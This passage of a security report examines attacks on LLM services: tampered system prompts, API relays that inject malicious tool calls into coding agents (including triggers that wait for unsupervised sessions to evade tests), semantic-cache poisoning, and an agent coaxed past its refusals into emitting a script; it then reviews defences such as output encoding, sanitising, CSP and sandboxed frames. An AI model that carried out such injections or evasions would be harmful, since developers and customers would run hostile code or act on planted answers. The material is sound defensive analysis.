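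The claim is also somewhat hard to reconcile with McKinsey's investigation. To establish that nobody had accessed client data, the forensics firm needed records of who had read what. If those records were good, they might well have shown a change to a prompt too, but if they were poor, finding "no evidence" of access is weak reassurance. McKinsey has an interest in the records being seen as good and CodeWall in their being seen as poor, and neither has published the logs.

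CodeWall makes a more modest claim in the same post, that prompts rarely have access controls, version history or monitoring for unauthorised changes. The post cites no survey to support this, but the claim is a better argument for concern. Many operators may have no record of prompt changes because they never set one up, which they can fix.

### Which changes come to light

Neither xAI's incidents nor McKinsey's is a confirmed case of an outside attacker changing a live system prompt. xAI attributed Grok's troubles to a bug and to unapproved edits, seemingly by its own employees. CodeWall, an outsider, did not report altering anything. Insiders may be the greater danger, since they already have access to the prompt. But an outsider with a specific aim, such as diverting customers' payments, might take care to keep the answers looking normal.

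People noticed the May edit because it was so clumsy. Anyone who asked about baseball could tell that something was wrong without knowing anything about South Africa, and thousands of other people could see the same reply. The February edit had a narrower effect, and users found it by reading the prompt. Users of a company's private chatbot usually can't see other people's answers or read the prompt, so an employee who got slightly skewed advice from Lilli would have had little to compare it with.

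There is some evidence of how much a system prompt can change a model's answers without causing an uproar. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, xAI's changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by July 11. Answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which supports the view that the prompts caused the shift.

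As far as anyone knows, these edits were authorised, so they were not tampering, but an attacker with the same access could have made them. When the reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not pick either side under the May 16 prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. Either response could pass for Grok's usual answer, and the difference became obvious only when someone asked both versions the same question.

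The reporters could make this comparison because xAI had disclosed its old prompts. They could not have done the same for the obsolete instructions of July 7 until xAI revealed them, which it did only after Grok had publicly praised Hitler. In May 2025, Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant to the user's question. If it was right, most of them are probably missing from any list of incidents.

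## Measurements and tests of relays and shared caches

A list of incidents includes only the changes that somebody noticed. Researchers can check relays more directly by opening an account, sending harmless requests and inspecting the responses. They can also set up a semantic cache and try to plant an answer in it. Several groups ran one of these two kinds of test in 2026.

### What encryption protects

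Encryption protects an answer on its way to and from a relay, but the relay decrypts the text and can rewrite it. Stricter certificate checks would make Marlow more certain that it had reached the right relay, but they would not show whether the relay had changed the answer.

A request may also pass through several relays in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller, who gets it from an aggregator, who uses a large commercial relay, which contacts the company running the model. The developer chooses only the reseller and can't see the rest. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that one compromised relay can make changes without the others detecting them.

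An altered answer is most dangerous when software acts on it. An agent's answers contain tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, install a software package or edit a file. Xie and colleagues treat coding agents as the worst case, because these agents run tool calls on the developer's machine with the developer's authority. An altered command may run within a few seconds, whereas an attacker who changes Marlow's telephone number has to wait for a customer to call it.

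### Two searches for relays that inject code

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free relays from public communities. One of the paid relays and eight of the free ones injected malicious code, or 2.1% of the total.

Crosley's detailed post about the paper describes the method. The researchers registered an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command could do no real damage. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it replaced a tool call with a command or package that an attacker controlled.

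That definition is strict, so the count probably includes few false alarms. But it may well be too low, because the researchers would have recorded a relay as clean if they never set off its trigger. One relay acted normally for the first 50 requests, and another injected code only when the agent was running without asking for approval and the project used Rust or Go.

The researchers also sent "canary" credentials through the relays. These were the researchers' own login keys, which nobody else had a legitimate reason to use. Seventeen relays later used the keys to an Amazon cloud account, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Crosley, all of these relays were free, and the wallet held less than $50. These figures are also minimums, since a relay that copies a key and keeps it for later leaves no trace.

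A relay's operator may not be responsible for an attack. In two further tests, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys and set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Strangers used the leaked key to generate 100 million tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text. The decoys handled 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval. Crosley explains that the sessions belonged to other people and reached the decoys because somebody had added the decoys to working relay chains. The developers whose sessions these were could not have known, because they had configured only the first relay. An honest operator can also install malicious software, as some may have done in March 2026, when attackers released malicious versions of the popular relay program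 LiteLLM.

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and confirmed no injections. They asked for code and setup instructions, then screened 3,332 responses over two rounds for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text. Their software flagged 91 responses from relays. Two of the researchers reviewed each one and, after settling three disagreements, judged them all harmless.

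### Why both results can be right

Suppose that 2.1% of relays inject code, as in the first study. The chance that a random sample of 20 relays contains none of them is

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65

So the second study would have found no injecting relays about two times in three, even if the first study's rate applied exactly. The second study's relays all charged for access, so the first study's paid relays may be the better comparison. There were only 28 of them, and one injected code (3.6%). At that rate, a sample of 20 would still contain no injecting relay 48% of the time.

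The calculation also works in the other direction. The highest rate at which a sample of 20 would come up empty at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Zero in 20 is therefore compatible with any rate from nothing up to about one relay in seven. (The first round has no screening results for one relay. With 19 relays, the two figures become 67% and 15%.)

Both calculations assume random samples, but neither group had one. Wu and colleagues found candidates by asking chatbots for recommendations, reading community lists and searching the web in English. They included only relays with an English-language site, payment by credit card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of no more than $15. Most of the relays in the earlier study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. An operator who takes credit cards is probably easier to trace than a stranger on a second-hand marketplace,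 and so has more to lose by injecting code. If so, the rate of injection should be lower in the later sample, though nobody has measured this effect.

None of the 3,332 responses from 20 relays contained a confirmed injection. Wu and colleagues calculate that, if the responses were independent, the true rate of confirmed injections would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But they warn that the responses may not be independent. Whether a response contains malicious code depends mainly on who runs the relay, and each relay supplied about 170 responses. Further clean responses from an honest relay therefore provide almost no evidence about other relays. The main benefit of sending each relay so many requests is that it helps rule out occasional cheating by that relay.

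The two groups also gave the relays different things to attack. The first used an agent that ran real commands. The second sent single requests and either forbade tool calls or offered the model no tools, so a relay that rewrites only tool calls would have had nothing to rewrite. Its requests also contained no passwords or long conversations. Waiting for 50 requests before injecting might not have hidden a relay for long, because the second group also planned to send each relay 135 knowledge questions per model. But a relay that waits for an unsupervised agent working on a Rust project would never have injected anything.

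The sensitivity of the second study's screening is also unknown, so it may have missed some malicious code. Together, the two studies show at most that a small minority of cheap and free relays were injecting code by April 2026. There is no good estimate for better-known services, only some evidence that the rate isn't very high.

### Disabled tools and unexplained text

Wu and colleagues also found that four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the requests had forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls. The official services returned none, and no relay returned any in the second round.

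These calls were harmless because they named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared, and the researchers' software didn't execute them. The relay might have dropped the restriction from the request, the service behind the relay might have ignored it, or a conversion between data formats might have lost it. None of these is necessarily an attack. But if Marlow had a chatbot that could issue refunds and switched off the refund tool in its requests, that setting might not be enough. Marlow's own software would also have to reject any refund call it hadn't allowed.

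The reported token counts are harder to explain. For one question to Astra, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted about 4,400. A relay that added its own long system prompt to every request would produce a fixed surplus of that size, but so would false accounting, and the researchers couldn't tell which it was. They could check the account balance at one of these relays, and it had charged for the extra tokens.

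If the extra text exists, these relays have been changing the instructions that the model receives, though the reason may be mundane. Another relay, with a surplus of about 59,500 tokens, seems to have passed requests through software built for a coding program, which would add its own instructions. A customer might even have agreed to this. Marlow could detect the added text by sending the same question to the relay and to the provider and comparing the token counts, which is much easier than inferring a hidden prompt from the answers.

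In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten also differed measurably from the official models in accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. The cheaper relays may have been secretly substituting cheaper models, but added instructions or different settings could also lower accuracy. With so few relays, the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

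A relay that passes such a test may still be substituting models. In simulations where about a quarter of Astra's answers came from its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged a problem only 4% of the time. A relay can also change after passing. One that charged the official price passed in early October but failed less than three weeks later, when it sometimes answered that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature.

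### Whether an agent or its developer notices

Neither search for malicious relays measured what happens to a developer who uses one. Two other groups tested this by running altered relays themselves, so their success rates describe the damage a malicious relay could do, not how many relays are malicious.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, wrote 400 malicious tool calls, split equally among those that ran an attacker's code, introduced bugs, stole private data and added compromised software packages. The researchers recorded coding agents working on three real bug reports, then replayed the sessions with one malicious call inserted at a random point. Each setup had 1,200 runs (400 calls × 3 bug reports). They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

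None of the agents blocked any malicious calls. This is less surprising for the first set of runs, in which the agents had permission to do anything without asking, but the stricter automatic modes also blocked none. Some of these modes ask a model to review risky actions, and the review request went through the same altered relay. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so a call inserted after the model had finished could still run.

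The experiment shows that the automatic checks didn't stop these calls, but not whether a careful developer would have approved them, because it left out the mode in which a person approves each action. A less careful developer might have had little reason for suspicion, because the share of tasks the agents completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested whether a developer's usual checks would reveal a relay's change to a model's answer. Their relay altered one field so that a bug fix also created a security hole. They tried this with five models on bug reports from Django, a web framework, and kept the 12 of 18 reports where the alteration worked reliably. A hidden security test failed in 69.0% of attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of normal runs. The public tests, which a developer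 would see, passed in 51.7% of attacked runs and roughly 60% of normal ones.

The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed. That can't be right, because only 51.7% of the attacked runs passed those tests. The published figures imply that between 21% and 52% of the runs both passed the public tests and contained the security hole. The overlap is clearer on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the attacked solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. Insecure programs can pass public tests because those tests check whether a program works.

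The attack also worked outside code. On a set of general agent tasks, the relay redirected the agent 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. Luo and colleagues point out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Prompt injection has to overcome the model's training to resist it, while a relay changes the answer after the model has finished.

Many developers can use relays, and may already do so. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 popular agents and chat programs for which the setting made sense let users supply their own key or choose their own compatible service.

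The three groups that studied agents also tested defences that a user can install without the provider's help.

| Defence | Tested by | Effect on the attack | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved web domains and packages | Liu and colleagues, as reported by Crosley | Blocked 100%, but 0% when the attacker planned around the list | Blocked 1.0% of harmless commands |
| List of approved web domains and packages | Fu and colleagues | Blocked 31–44% | 30–44% of the calls it blocked were harmless |
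| Software that scores tool calls for unusual features | Liu and colleagues, as reported by Crosley | Flagged 89% of plain injections and about half of the more evasive ones | Flagged 6.7% of harmless calls |
| Review by a separate model, reached without the relay | Fu and colleagues | Blocked 39–64% | 9–53% of the calls it blocked were harmless |
| Four defences designed against prompt injection | Luo and colleagues | Cut the attack's success from 75% to 46–53% | Cut completed tasks from 87% to 38–72% |

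The approved list blocked every attack in one study and fewer than half in the other, most likely because the studies used different attacks. The first used commands that downloaded something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package, which the list is designed to check. In the second, 123 of the 400 malicious calls wrote or edited files, and many of those, such as an edit that inserts a bug, would have contained no site or package name for the list to check.

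The figures in the columns on normal work are not directly comparable. The 1.0% is the share of harmless commands that the list blocked, while the 30–44% is the share of blocked calls that turned out to be harmless. The second figure can be high even when a defence rarely interrupts people. But a developer who investigated every alert would often find nothing wrong, and might start approving blocked calls without looking.

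The range for the model reviewers comes partly from differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least disruptive, with harmless calls making up 9–14% of its blocks. When the alterations were harder to spot, Kimi-2.7 Code blocked about as many attacks, but 49–53% of its blocks were mistakes. All these figures come from just three bug reports, with one run per combination of report and attack, so small differences between reviewers mean little.

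Liu and colleagues also tested a log that records each request and response where the relay can't alter them. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but it lets a developer find out afterwards which sessions went through the relay and what came back. None of the defences in the table can establish where a tool call came from. That would take something like a signature from the provider or a relay that can prove what software it runs.

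### How a shared cache spreads a planted answer

A semantic cache can send a customer someone else's false answer even when the relay and the model are both honest. The weakness lies in how it decides that two questions are alike. The cache uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Dana asks a question *p*, the cache compares it with each stored question *q* and reuses the stored answer if

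sim(*f*(*p*), *f*(*q*)) ≥ τ

Here *f* is the embedding model, sim measures how similar two lists are, and τ is a threshold the operator sets.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, showed that an ordinary user without write access to the cache can often plant an entry just by asking a question. The attacker asks a question that makes the chatbot write a harmful answer, and words it so that its numbers are close to those of a question other customers are likely to ask, even though the two questions can have quite different meanings. The service saves the attacker's question and answer, as it would anyone's. When Dana asks the ordinary question, the cache finds the attacker's entry and sends her the harmful answer without calling the model.

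Dana only has to ask a common question to become a victim, whereas the victim of a script in a saved conversation has to open a link or a transcript.

The designers of a semantic cache can't simply remove the weakness, because the cache has to match texts with similar meanings, such as "Where is my parcel?" and "Where's my package?" A good cryptographic hash function does nearly the opposite. It turns a text into a short code that changes completely if one letter changes, which makes it very hard to find a different text with the same code. Raising the similarity threshold τ makes collisions harder to produce, but it also makes the cache miss more of the genuine matches that save money.

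Zhang and colleagues give a simple bound on this trade-off. Let *h* be the share of questions that match a stored entry, and *g* the share for which that entry's answer would be correct. Then the share of matches that are wrong is at least

1 − *g* ÷ *h*

Suppose a stored answer would suit 20% of the questions Marlow receives, but a loose threshold matches it to 25% of them. At least 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 20% of the matches are then wrong, because at most 20 of every 25 matched questions can suit the answer. This bound covers ordinary mistakes made without an attacker, and it doesn't measure how easily someone could cause a particular wrong answer.

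The researchers planted cache entries intended to match 50 ordinary questions. In GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, the questions retrieved a planted entry 83% to 87% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. The returned answer followed the attacker's instructions less often, 77% to 81% of the time, probably because the model sometimes refused to write what the attacker wanted. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the match rates were 78–81% and 87–88%, respectively. Without an attack, no question retrieved the wrong entry.

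The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses. When the researchers prepared the attack with one small public model and tried it on a cache that used another, the match rate was between 50% and 87%. When the attack and the cache used the same model, it was at least 92%. Keeping the choice of model secret would therefore help Marlow somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

These rates assume that the attacker has picked the right question and that the planted entry is in the cache when the victim asks it. At Marlow, somebody has probably asked about late parcels already, and their wording might be closer to Dana's than the attacker's is, in which case the cache would return the earlier answer. Entries also expire, so an attacker might do best just after an old one has lapsed, or with a question that has only just become common, such as one about a strike that began that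 morning. The study didn't measure how often an attacker would succeed on a busy service with real customers.

The damage is greater when the cached answer contains an action. Zhang and colleagues planted entries in the cache of a tool-using agent, which then chose the right tool in 8.7% of tasks, down from 93.2%. In a separate demonstration, an attacker planted a cache entry ordering a financial agent to sell 5,000 shares in a company. When another user later asked the agent about market news, it placed the order from that user's account. Reusing a cached explanation of what a share is might be a sensible way to save money, but reusing an order to sell shares is hard to justify even when nobody is attacking.

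### What it costs to defend a shared cache

The most effective defence that Zhang and colleagues discuss is to give each user a separate cache. Dana could then receive cached answers only to her own earlier questions, and a planted entry would affect only the attacker. However, separate caches would remove most of the benefit of caching. Few customers ask Marlow the same thing twice, so the server would call the model far more often and store many near-identical answers. Marlow should keep answers about a particular customer's parcel separate anyway to protect privacy, so the real loss would be on general questions, such as how long a refund takes.

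Salting uses fewer resources. It adds secret text to every question before the cache converts the question into numbers, so an attacker who doesn't know the text can't calculate exactly which numbers a question will produce. But everyone's questions get the same secret text, and questions that had similar numbers without it tend to have similar numbers with it. Salting cut the attack's match rate in GPTCache by at most 21 percentage points, which still left it above 60%.

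The researchers also considered refusing to store questions that look unnatural. They measured this with perplexity, a score that is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to each successive word. An attacker's question may score highly because it contains odd strings of words, but so may a customer's question that contains a tracking number, a foreign address or several typing mistakes. If Marlow refuses to store the customer's question, the customer still gets an answer from the model, so a false alarm does little harm.

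As an invented example of normal use, suppose such a filter blocks 90% of poisoned entries and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate ones, and Marlow's cache receives 10,000 new entries a month, ten of them poisoned. Each month, the filter would reject about nine poisoned entries and 500 legitimate ones. About 98% of its rejections would be mistakes, so it would make little sense for staff to investigate each one as a suspected attack.

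The extra running cost would be small. If the cache had been answering 40 of every 100 questions and lost 5% of those matches, it would answer 38, and the model would handle 62 instead of 60. Marlow's model calls would rise by about 3%, and two customers in every hundred would wait a little longer. That is probably better than using separate caches, unless the rejected entries are the most popular ones.

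The filter would still let through about one poisoned entry in ten, and a single entry could affect many customers if they ask the question it matches. Attackers may also adapt once they know how the filter works. The approved list for coding agents blocked every attack until the attacker planned around it, and then it blocked none, so Marlow would be wise to expect this filter to become somewhat less effective too.

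## Making the display safe: encoding, sanitising and isolation

Checks on relays and caches miss some harmful text, so a page needs to display any answer safely, wherever it came from. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose text may be hostile. This is easy if the answers are plain text, but harder when the operator wants bold type, links or interactive forms.

### One answer displayed in two ways

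Suppose Marlow's chatbot sends Dana this answer:

`Refunds take <b>three</b> days.`

In HTML, `<b>` starts bold type and `</b>` ends it. If Marlow's page inserts the answer as HTML, Dana sees "three" in bold, without the tags. Bold type is harmless, but the browser would also interpret an element that starts JavaScript.

With output encoding, the page would contain this instead, where `&lt;` displays a less-than sign and `&gt;` a greater-than sign:

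`Refunds take &lt;b&gt;three&lt;/b&gt; days.`

Dana now sees the original answer with its tags, which is untidy but can't run anything. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists five characters to replace in ordinary page text: the ampersand, the two angle brackets, and the straight single and double quotation marks.

A page that displays answers with JavaScript can get the same result by assigning the answer to an element's `textContent` property, which never parses HTML. Developers should use only one of the two methods, because if Marlow's page used both, Dana would see `&lt;b&gt;` on her screen. Most web frameworks encode text by default, but they also provide ways to insert raw HTML, and a developer who wants the chatbot's bold type to work may well use one.

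Neither method affects whether the answer is true. If refunds really take ten days, Dana still gets the wrong answer.

### Why each destination needs its own encoding

Browsers read page text, attributes, web addresses and scripts by different rules, so a character that is harmless in one may have a special meaning in another.

| Where the text goes | What can go wrong | Protection |
|---|---|---|
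| Page text | An angle bracket starts a tag | HTML encoding |
| An attribute, such as a tooltip | A quotation mark ends the value early | Quotation marks around the value, and HTML attribute encoding |
| One value in a web address | An ampersand starts another value | Percent-encoding of the value, then HTML attribute encoding of the address |
| A whole web address | The address runs JavaScript instead of opening a page | A check that the address starts with http or https, then HTML attribute encoding |
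| A string of text in a script | A quotation mark ends the string, and the rest becomes code | An encoder designed for JavaScript strings inside HTML |

Suppose Dana's surname is O'Hara and the page puts it in a tooltip attribute enclosed in single quotation marks. The browser treats the apostrophe as the end of the tooltip and reads "Hara" as the start of another attribute. Encoding the apostrophe prevents this. But if the developer leaves out the quotation marks, a space ends the value, and encoding the usual five characters doesn't change spaces.

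In a web address, an ampersand separates one value from the next. If the chatbot writes a link that searches Marlow's site for "lost & damaged", HTML encoding turns the ampersand into `&amp;`. The browser turns it back before following the link, so the site searches only for "lost". Percent-encoding writes the ampersand as `%26`, which the browser leaves unchanged.

Percent-encoding protects a value inside an address, but it can't make a whole address safe, because some addresses make the browser run JavaScript. The page therefore has to check how the address begins. React 19, a recent version of a popular web framework, blocks such addresses in links and images. OWASP warns that applications still need their own checks, since an ordinary web address can also lead somewhere Marlow doesn't want to send its customers.

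HTML encoding is least useful around scripts. Some attributes contain JavaScript that runs when, for example, the user clicks a button. The browser decodes the attribute before it interprets the JavaScript, which undoes the encoding. Inside a script element the browser doesn't decode HTML, so a name like O'Hara would appear with its apostrophe still encoded. The simplest solution is to keep the model's text out of scripts and have prewritten code read it as data.

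These differences also explain why one filter on Marlow's server can't encode every answer correctly. The filter can't detect whether the text will end up in a paragraph, a link or a script. OWASP therefore recommends encoding text as close as possible to where it appears.

### Keeping the formatting

If Marlow displayed every answer as plain text, Dana would see asterisks instead of bold type and couldn't click her tracking link. To show bold type and working links, the page has to turn some of the model's text into HTML, and the order of the steps matters.

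The display code should first convert the Markdown with raw HTML disabled. The model can then write `**three**` to get bold type, but `<b>three</b>` appears as text, because only the converter can produce HTML. TanStack recommends this setting for AI output and makes it the default in its Markdown library for web developers.

Next, the page should sanitise the HTML that the converter produced. This is needed even after the raw HTML has been removed, because converters have bugs, and any extensions that draw diagrams or colour program code write HTML too. Marlow's approved list could contain just paragraphs, lists, bold type and links. It should leave out forms, because a fake login form can collect passwords without a script.

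Sanitising Markdown before converting it to HTML works less well than sanitising the resulting HTML. The sample code in Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) checks the Markdown. A Markdown link contains no HTML, so the sanitiser has nothing to remove, and the safety of the finished link depends entirely on the converter. The sample would also stop a harmless answer that showed a script tag as a code example, because an HTML sanitiser doesn't recognise Markdown's code formatting. In more recent advice from Google's Chrome team, Nalpas (2026) recommends sanitising the converted elements.

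The page then has to restrict link and image addresses. The approved list in Nalpas's sample doesn't limit where images and links point, so it wouldn't stop an image whose address carried private text to an attacker. Marlow could remove images, or allow them only from one folder on its own server. Approving a whole domain is riskier because the domain may host a service that forwards requests elsewhere, as in the EchoLeak attack. Marlow could make only links to its own tracking pages clickable and show any other address in full as plain text.

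Finally, the page inserts the result without changing it further. OWASP warns that modifying sanitised content can easily undo the protection. Suppose Marlow's page searches the finished HTML for parcel numbers and replaces each one with a tracking link. If a number appears inside a tooltip, the quotation marks in the new link end the tooltip early and the browser reads the rest as markup. Marlow should add the links before sanitising. Restricting addresses after sanitising is safer, provided the code only removes elements or attributes and doesn't edit the HTML as a string.

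The sanitiser itself also needs regular updates, since researchers keep finding ways past sanitisers and browsers change how they interpret HTML.

### Streamed answers

A page that displays an answer as the model writes it receives the text in fragments. The example might arrive as `Refunds take <`, then `b>three</`, then `b> days.` No fragment contains a complete tag, so a filter that checks each one separately finds nothing. If the page then joins the fragments and inserts them as HTML, the browser displays "three" in bold. A filter can miss a script in the same way. An attacker doesn't need to choose where the breaks fall, because fragments are often only a few characters long.

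Later text can also change the meaning of earlier text. A single asterisk may begin a list item, italic type or bold type, depending on what follows. TanStack recommends turning off front matter, a block of settings at the top of some Markdown files, because a closing marker that arrives late could make the parser treat the start of an answer as settings.

The safe approach is to check all the text received so far, but that takes more work. If an answer arrives in *n* fragments of *k* characters each and the page checks everything again after each fragment, it processes

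*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

characters in total. For an answer of 2,000 characters in 400 fragments of five, that is 5 × 400 × 401 ÷ 2 = 401,000 characters, about 200 times the length of the answer. This cost may tempt developers to check only the newest fragment. Marlow could instead update the page after every tenth fragment, which reduces the total to 41,000 characters and makes the text appear a little less smoothly.

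Chrome for Developers recommends that the page stop displaying the answer if the sanitiser removes anything, because the content may be dangerous and the cleaned version is no longer what the model wrote. That could leave Dana with half an answer. But if the converter already blocks raw HTML, the sanitiser should rarely need to remove anything, so a removal would be a good reason to alert Marlow's staff.

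### Saved answers and forgotten screens

If Marlow starts sanitising answers today, its database will still contain last year's unsanitised ones. A clerk who opens an old transcript could run a script that someone planted before the fix, unless the transcript page applies the same steps as the chat page.

It is better for Marlow to save the original text of each answer and make it safe every time a page displays it, rather than clean it once and save only the result. A sanitiser can't remove something that nobody yet knows is dangerous, but with this approach a later update protects old answers too. The company may also want to reuse the original text in an email or a mobile app, which would need different encoding.

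The same applies to cached answers. Nalpas suggests a light check before a page displays an answer saved in the browser. This seems too little, because the sample code keeps these answers in local storage, which any script on the page can change. A script that ran once could leave text there for the page to display on the next visit.

Every screen that shows the model's text needs protection, including the ones developers forget. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes a security test of an unnamed web application with a text editor and an AI agent. The editor contained a piece of code as harmless plain text. The testers got the agent to repeat the code in a separate panel for proposed changes, where the browser ran it. The agent refused at first but complied after a series of neutral-looking requests, so its refusals were a poor substitute for sanitising the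 panel. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations include previews and HTML display in their security tests.

Hensitskyi's account covers one application. There seem to be few, if any, controlled tests of these display defences in LLM applications, and no good survey of how many services use them. The evidence for them comes mainly from how browsers work and from long experience with ordinary websites. This evidence supports encoding fairly strongly, because a browser treats HTML from a model like any other HTML, but it doesn't show how often chatbot developers set these defences up incorrectly.

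### Limiting what an injected script can do

A browser feature called Trusted Types makes it harder for developers to leave a screen unprotected by mistake. When it is on, the browser rejects plain text at the points where JavaScript would insert it as HTML, and accepts only content from a function that the developers have approved. A panel they forgot to protect would then stop working instead of running a script. OWASP calls Trusted Types one of the few controls that eliminate whole classes of flaw in a page's own JavaScript, and recommends it for browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome. Unsafe HTML could still get through if the approved function doesn't remove it.

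A Content Security Policy (CSP) can stop an injected script from running even if the page inserts it. In the strictest common setup, the server creates a random value, called a nonce, each time it sends the page, and the browser runs only scripts labelled with that value. An attacker who planted a script in an earlier answer can't know the new nonce, so the browser blocks the script. If a script runs anyway, the policy's limits on outside addresses leave it fewer ways to send data out.

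A CSP won't remove a false telephone number or a misleading link. OWASP considers it an extra layer, not the main defence, because developers can easily make mistakes when writing one. A single policy for a whole company tends to break older applications, and the exceptions made for them leave gaps. Marlow would be better off writing separate, narrow policies for its chat page and its clerks' transcript page.

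HttpOnly limits a script to using the visitor's session while the page is open, but only if the session ID is in a cookie. Some applications keep the ID in local storage, where the setting doesn't apply. Hensitskyi reports that the testers' script sent out a session ID, but says in one place that the ID came from local storage and in another that it came from cookies, so it isn't clear whether HttpOnly would have protected it.

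### Running untrusted code in a frame

Sometimes an operator wants to run code that it didn't write. For example, Marlow might let a mapping company display an interactive route inside the chat. Encoding would turn the map into unreadable text, and sanitising would remove the scripts it needs. The usual solution is to run the scripts in a sandboxed frame with limited permissions.

Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, explains why one frame isn't always enough. Barthelet is the chief technology officer of Alpic, which hosts such apps. Browsers separate pages by origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port in an address. If a chatbot's page puts an app's HTML directly into an ordinary frame, the app shares the chatbot's origin. The app's scripts could then read the chatbot's stored data if the CSP allowed them to run.

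Sandboxing the frame gives the app an origin that matches nothing else. This stops the app from reaching the chatbot's page, but also from saving anything in the browser, such as the user's map settings. A developer can restore storage by letting the frame keep its real origin, which in this case is the chatbot's own. But if the frame may also run scripts, the app can then remove the sandbox and reload itself without restrictions.

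The solution is to load the frame from a different domain. An outer frame loads a small wrapper from an address reserved for that app, and an inner frame holds the app itself. Each app can then save its own data but can't read the chatbot's data or another app's. The Claude example in Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* generates the reserved address by hashing the address of the app's server and using the first 32 characters of the result as a subdomain, so different servers get different origins. Cookies can still be shared between apps, because a website can set a cookie that covers all its subdomains.

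The frame protects what is outside it, but the mapping company could still show Dana a false delivery date or a convincing request for her password inside it. She might not notice where Marlow's page ends and the map begins.

### Interfaces written by tools and models

Chatbots increasingly display whole interfaces, such as forms and charts. The two main ways to make these safe are to isolate their HTML and JavaScript in a frame and to let the model use only components that the operator has already written.

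Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Its first official extension, MCP Apps, lets a tool return an interactive page. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that this means running code that the chat program's operator didn't write. To isolate the page, MCP Apps runs it in a sandboxed frame, where it communicates with the chat program through messages that the program can log. The program can also inspect the HTML in advance and ask the user to approve any tool call that the page starts, but these two protections work only if the program uses them.

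According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the page can't read the chat program's cookies or storage, and it can contact only the outside domains that the tool's server has declared. A dishonest server can therefore declare its own domain and receive whatever the user types into the page. The restriction protects users better when an honest server's page displays an attacker's text, because the server is unlikely to have declared the attacker's domain.

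The page is also allowed to add messages to the conversation, call tools and, in the launch announcement's words, "quietly update the model's context for later". A hostile page could use these features for prompt injection without escaping from its frame. If Marlow's chatbot could issue refunds, Marlow would want to require the user's approval for any refund a page requested, and to treat text from the page as untrusted.

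A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), an open-source project that Google introduced, takes the approved-components approach. According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, the model's side and the display agree on a catalog of components, and the model sends a description naming the ones to show. The display builds them from its own code and never receives HTML or scripts. For Marlow, the model might request a parcel card and supply a tracking number and a delivery date. Marlow's developers would have written everything else on the card. Google's *Introducing A2UI* argues that this approach leaves developers in control of appearance and security.

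The safety of this approach depends on what the catalog contains. A2UI's basic catalog has 18 components, including images, video and audio, and 14 functions, one of which opens a web address. An image could still carry private text to an attacker unless the display limits where images come from. The version 1.0 specification, A2UI (2025), has stronger protection for opening an address, which it allows only in response to a user's action. It also requires the display to reject any function that isn't in the catalog. That version is still a release candidate, and A2UI describes the project as an early public preview, so the software Marlow installs today may not enforce these rules.

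A catalog can also contain instructions that A2UI's software adds to the system prompt. Anyone who can edit these instructions can change how the model behaves, so operators should protect the catalog as carefully as their prompt store.

Google suggests combining the two approaches, with approved components for standard elements and isolated frames for unusual ones. In its demonstration, a model's response includes the complete code of a Pong game. An approved component runs the game in a frame, while ordinary components show the score. The rule against sending code no longer protects that part of the display, which depends on the frame for its safety. A2UI leaves developers to sandbox the custom components they write.

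Approved components are probably the better choice for a service like Marlow's, which needs a few kinds of card and button. A data-analysis service whose users want unusual charts may have to use frames. Neither approach would make a false telephone number look less official, and showing it on one of Marlow's own cards might make it more convincing.

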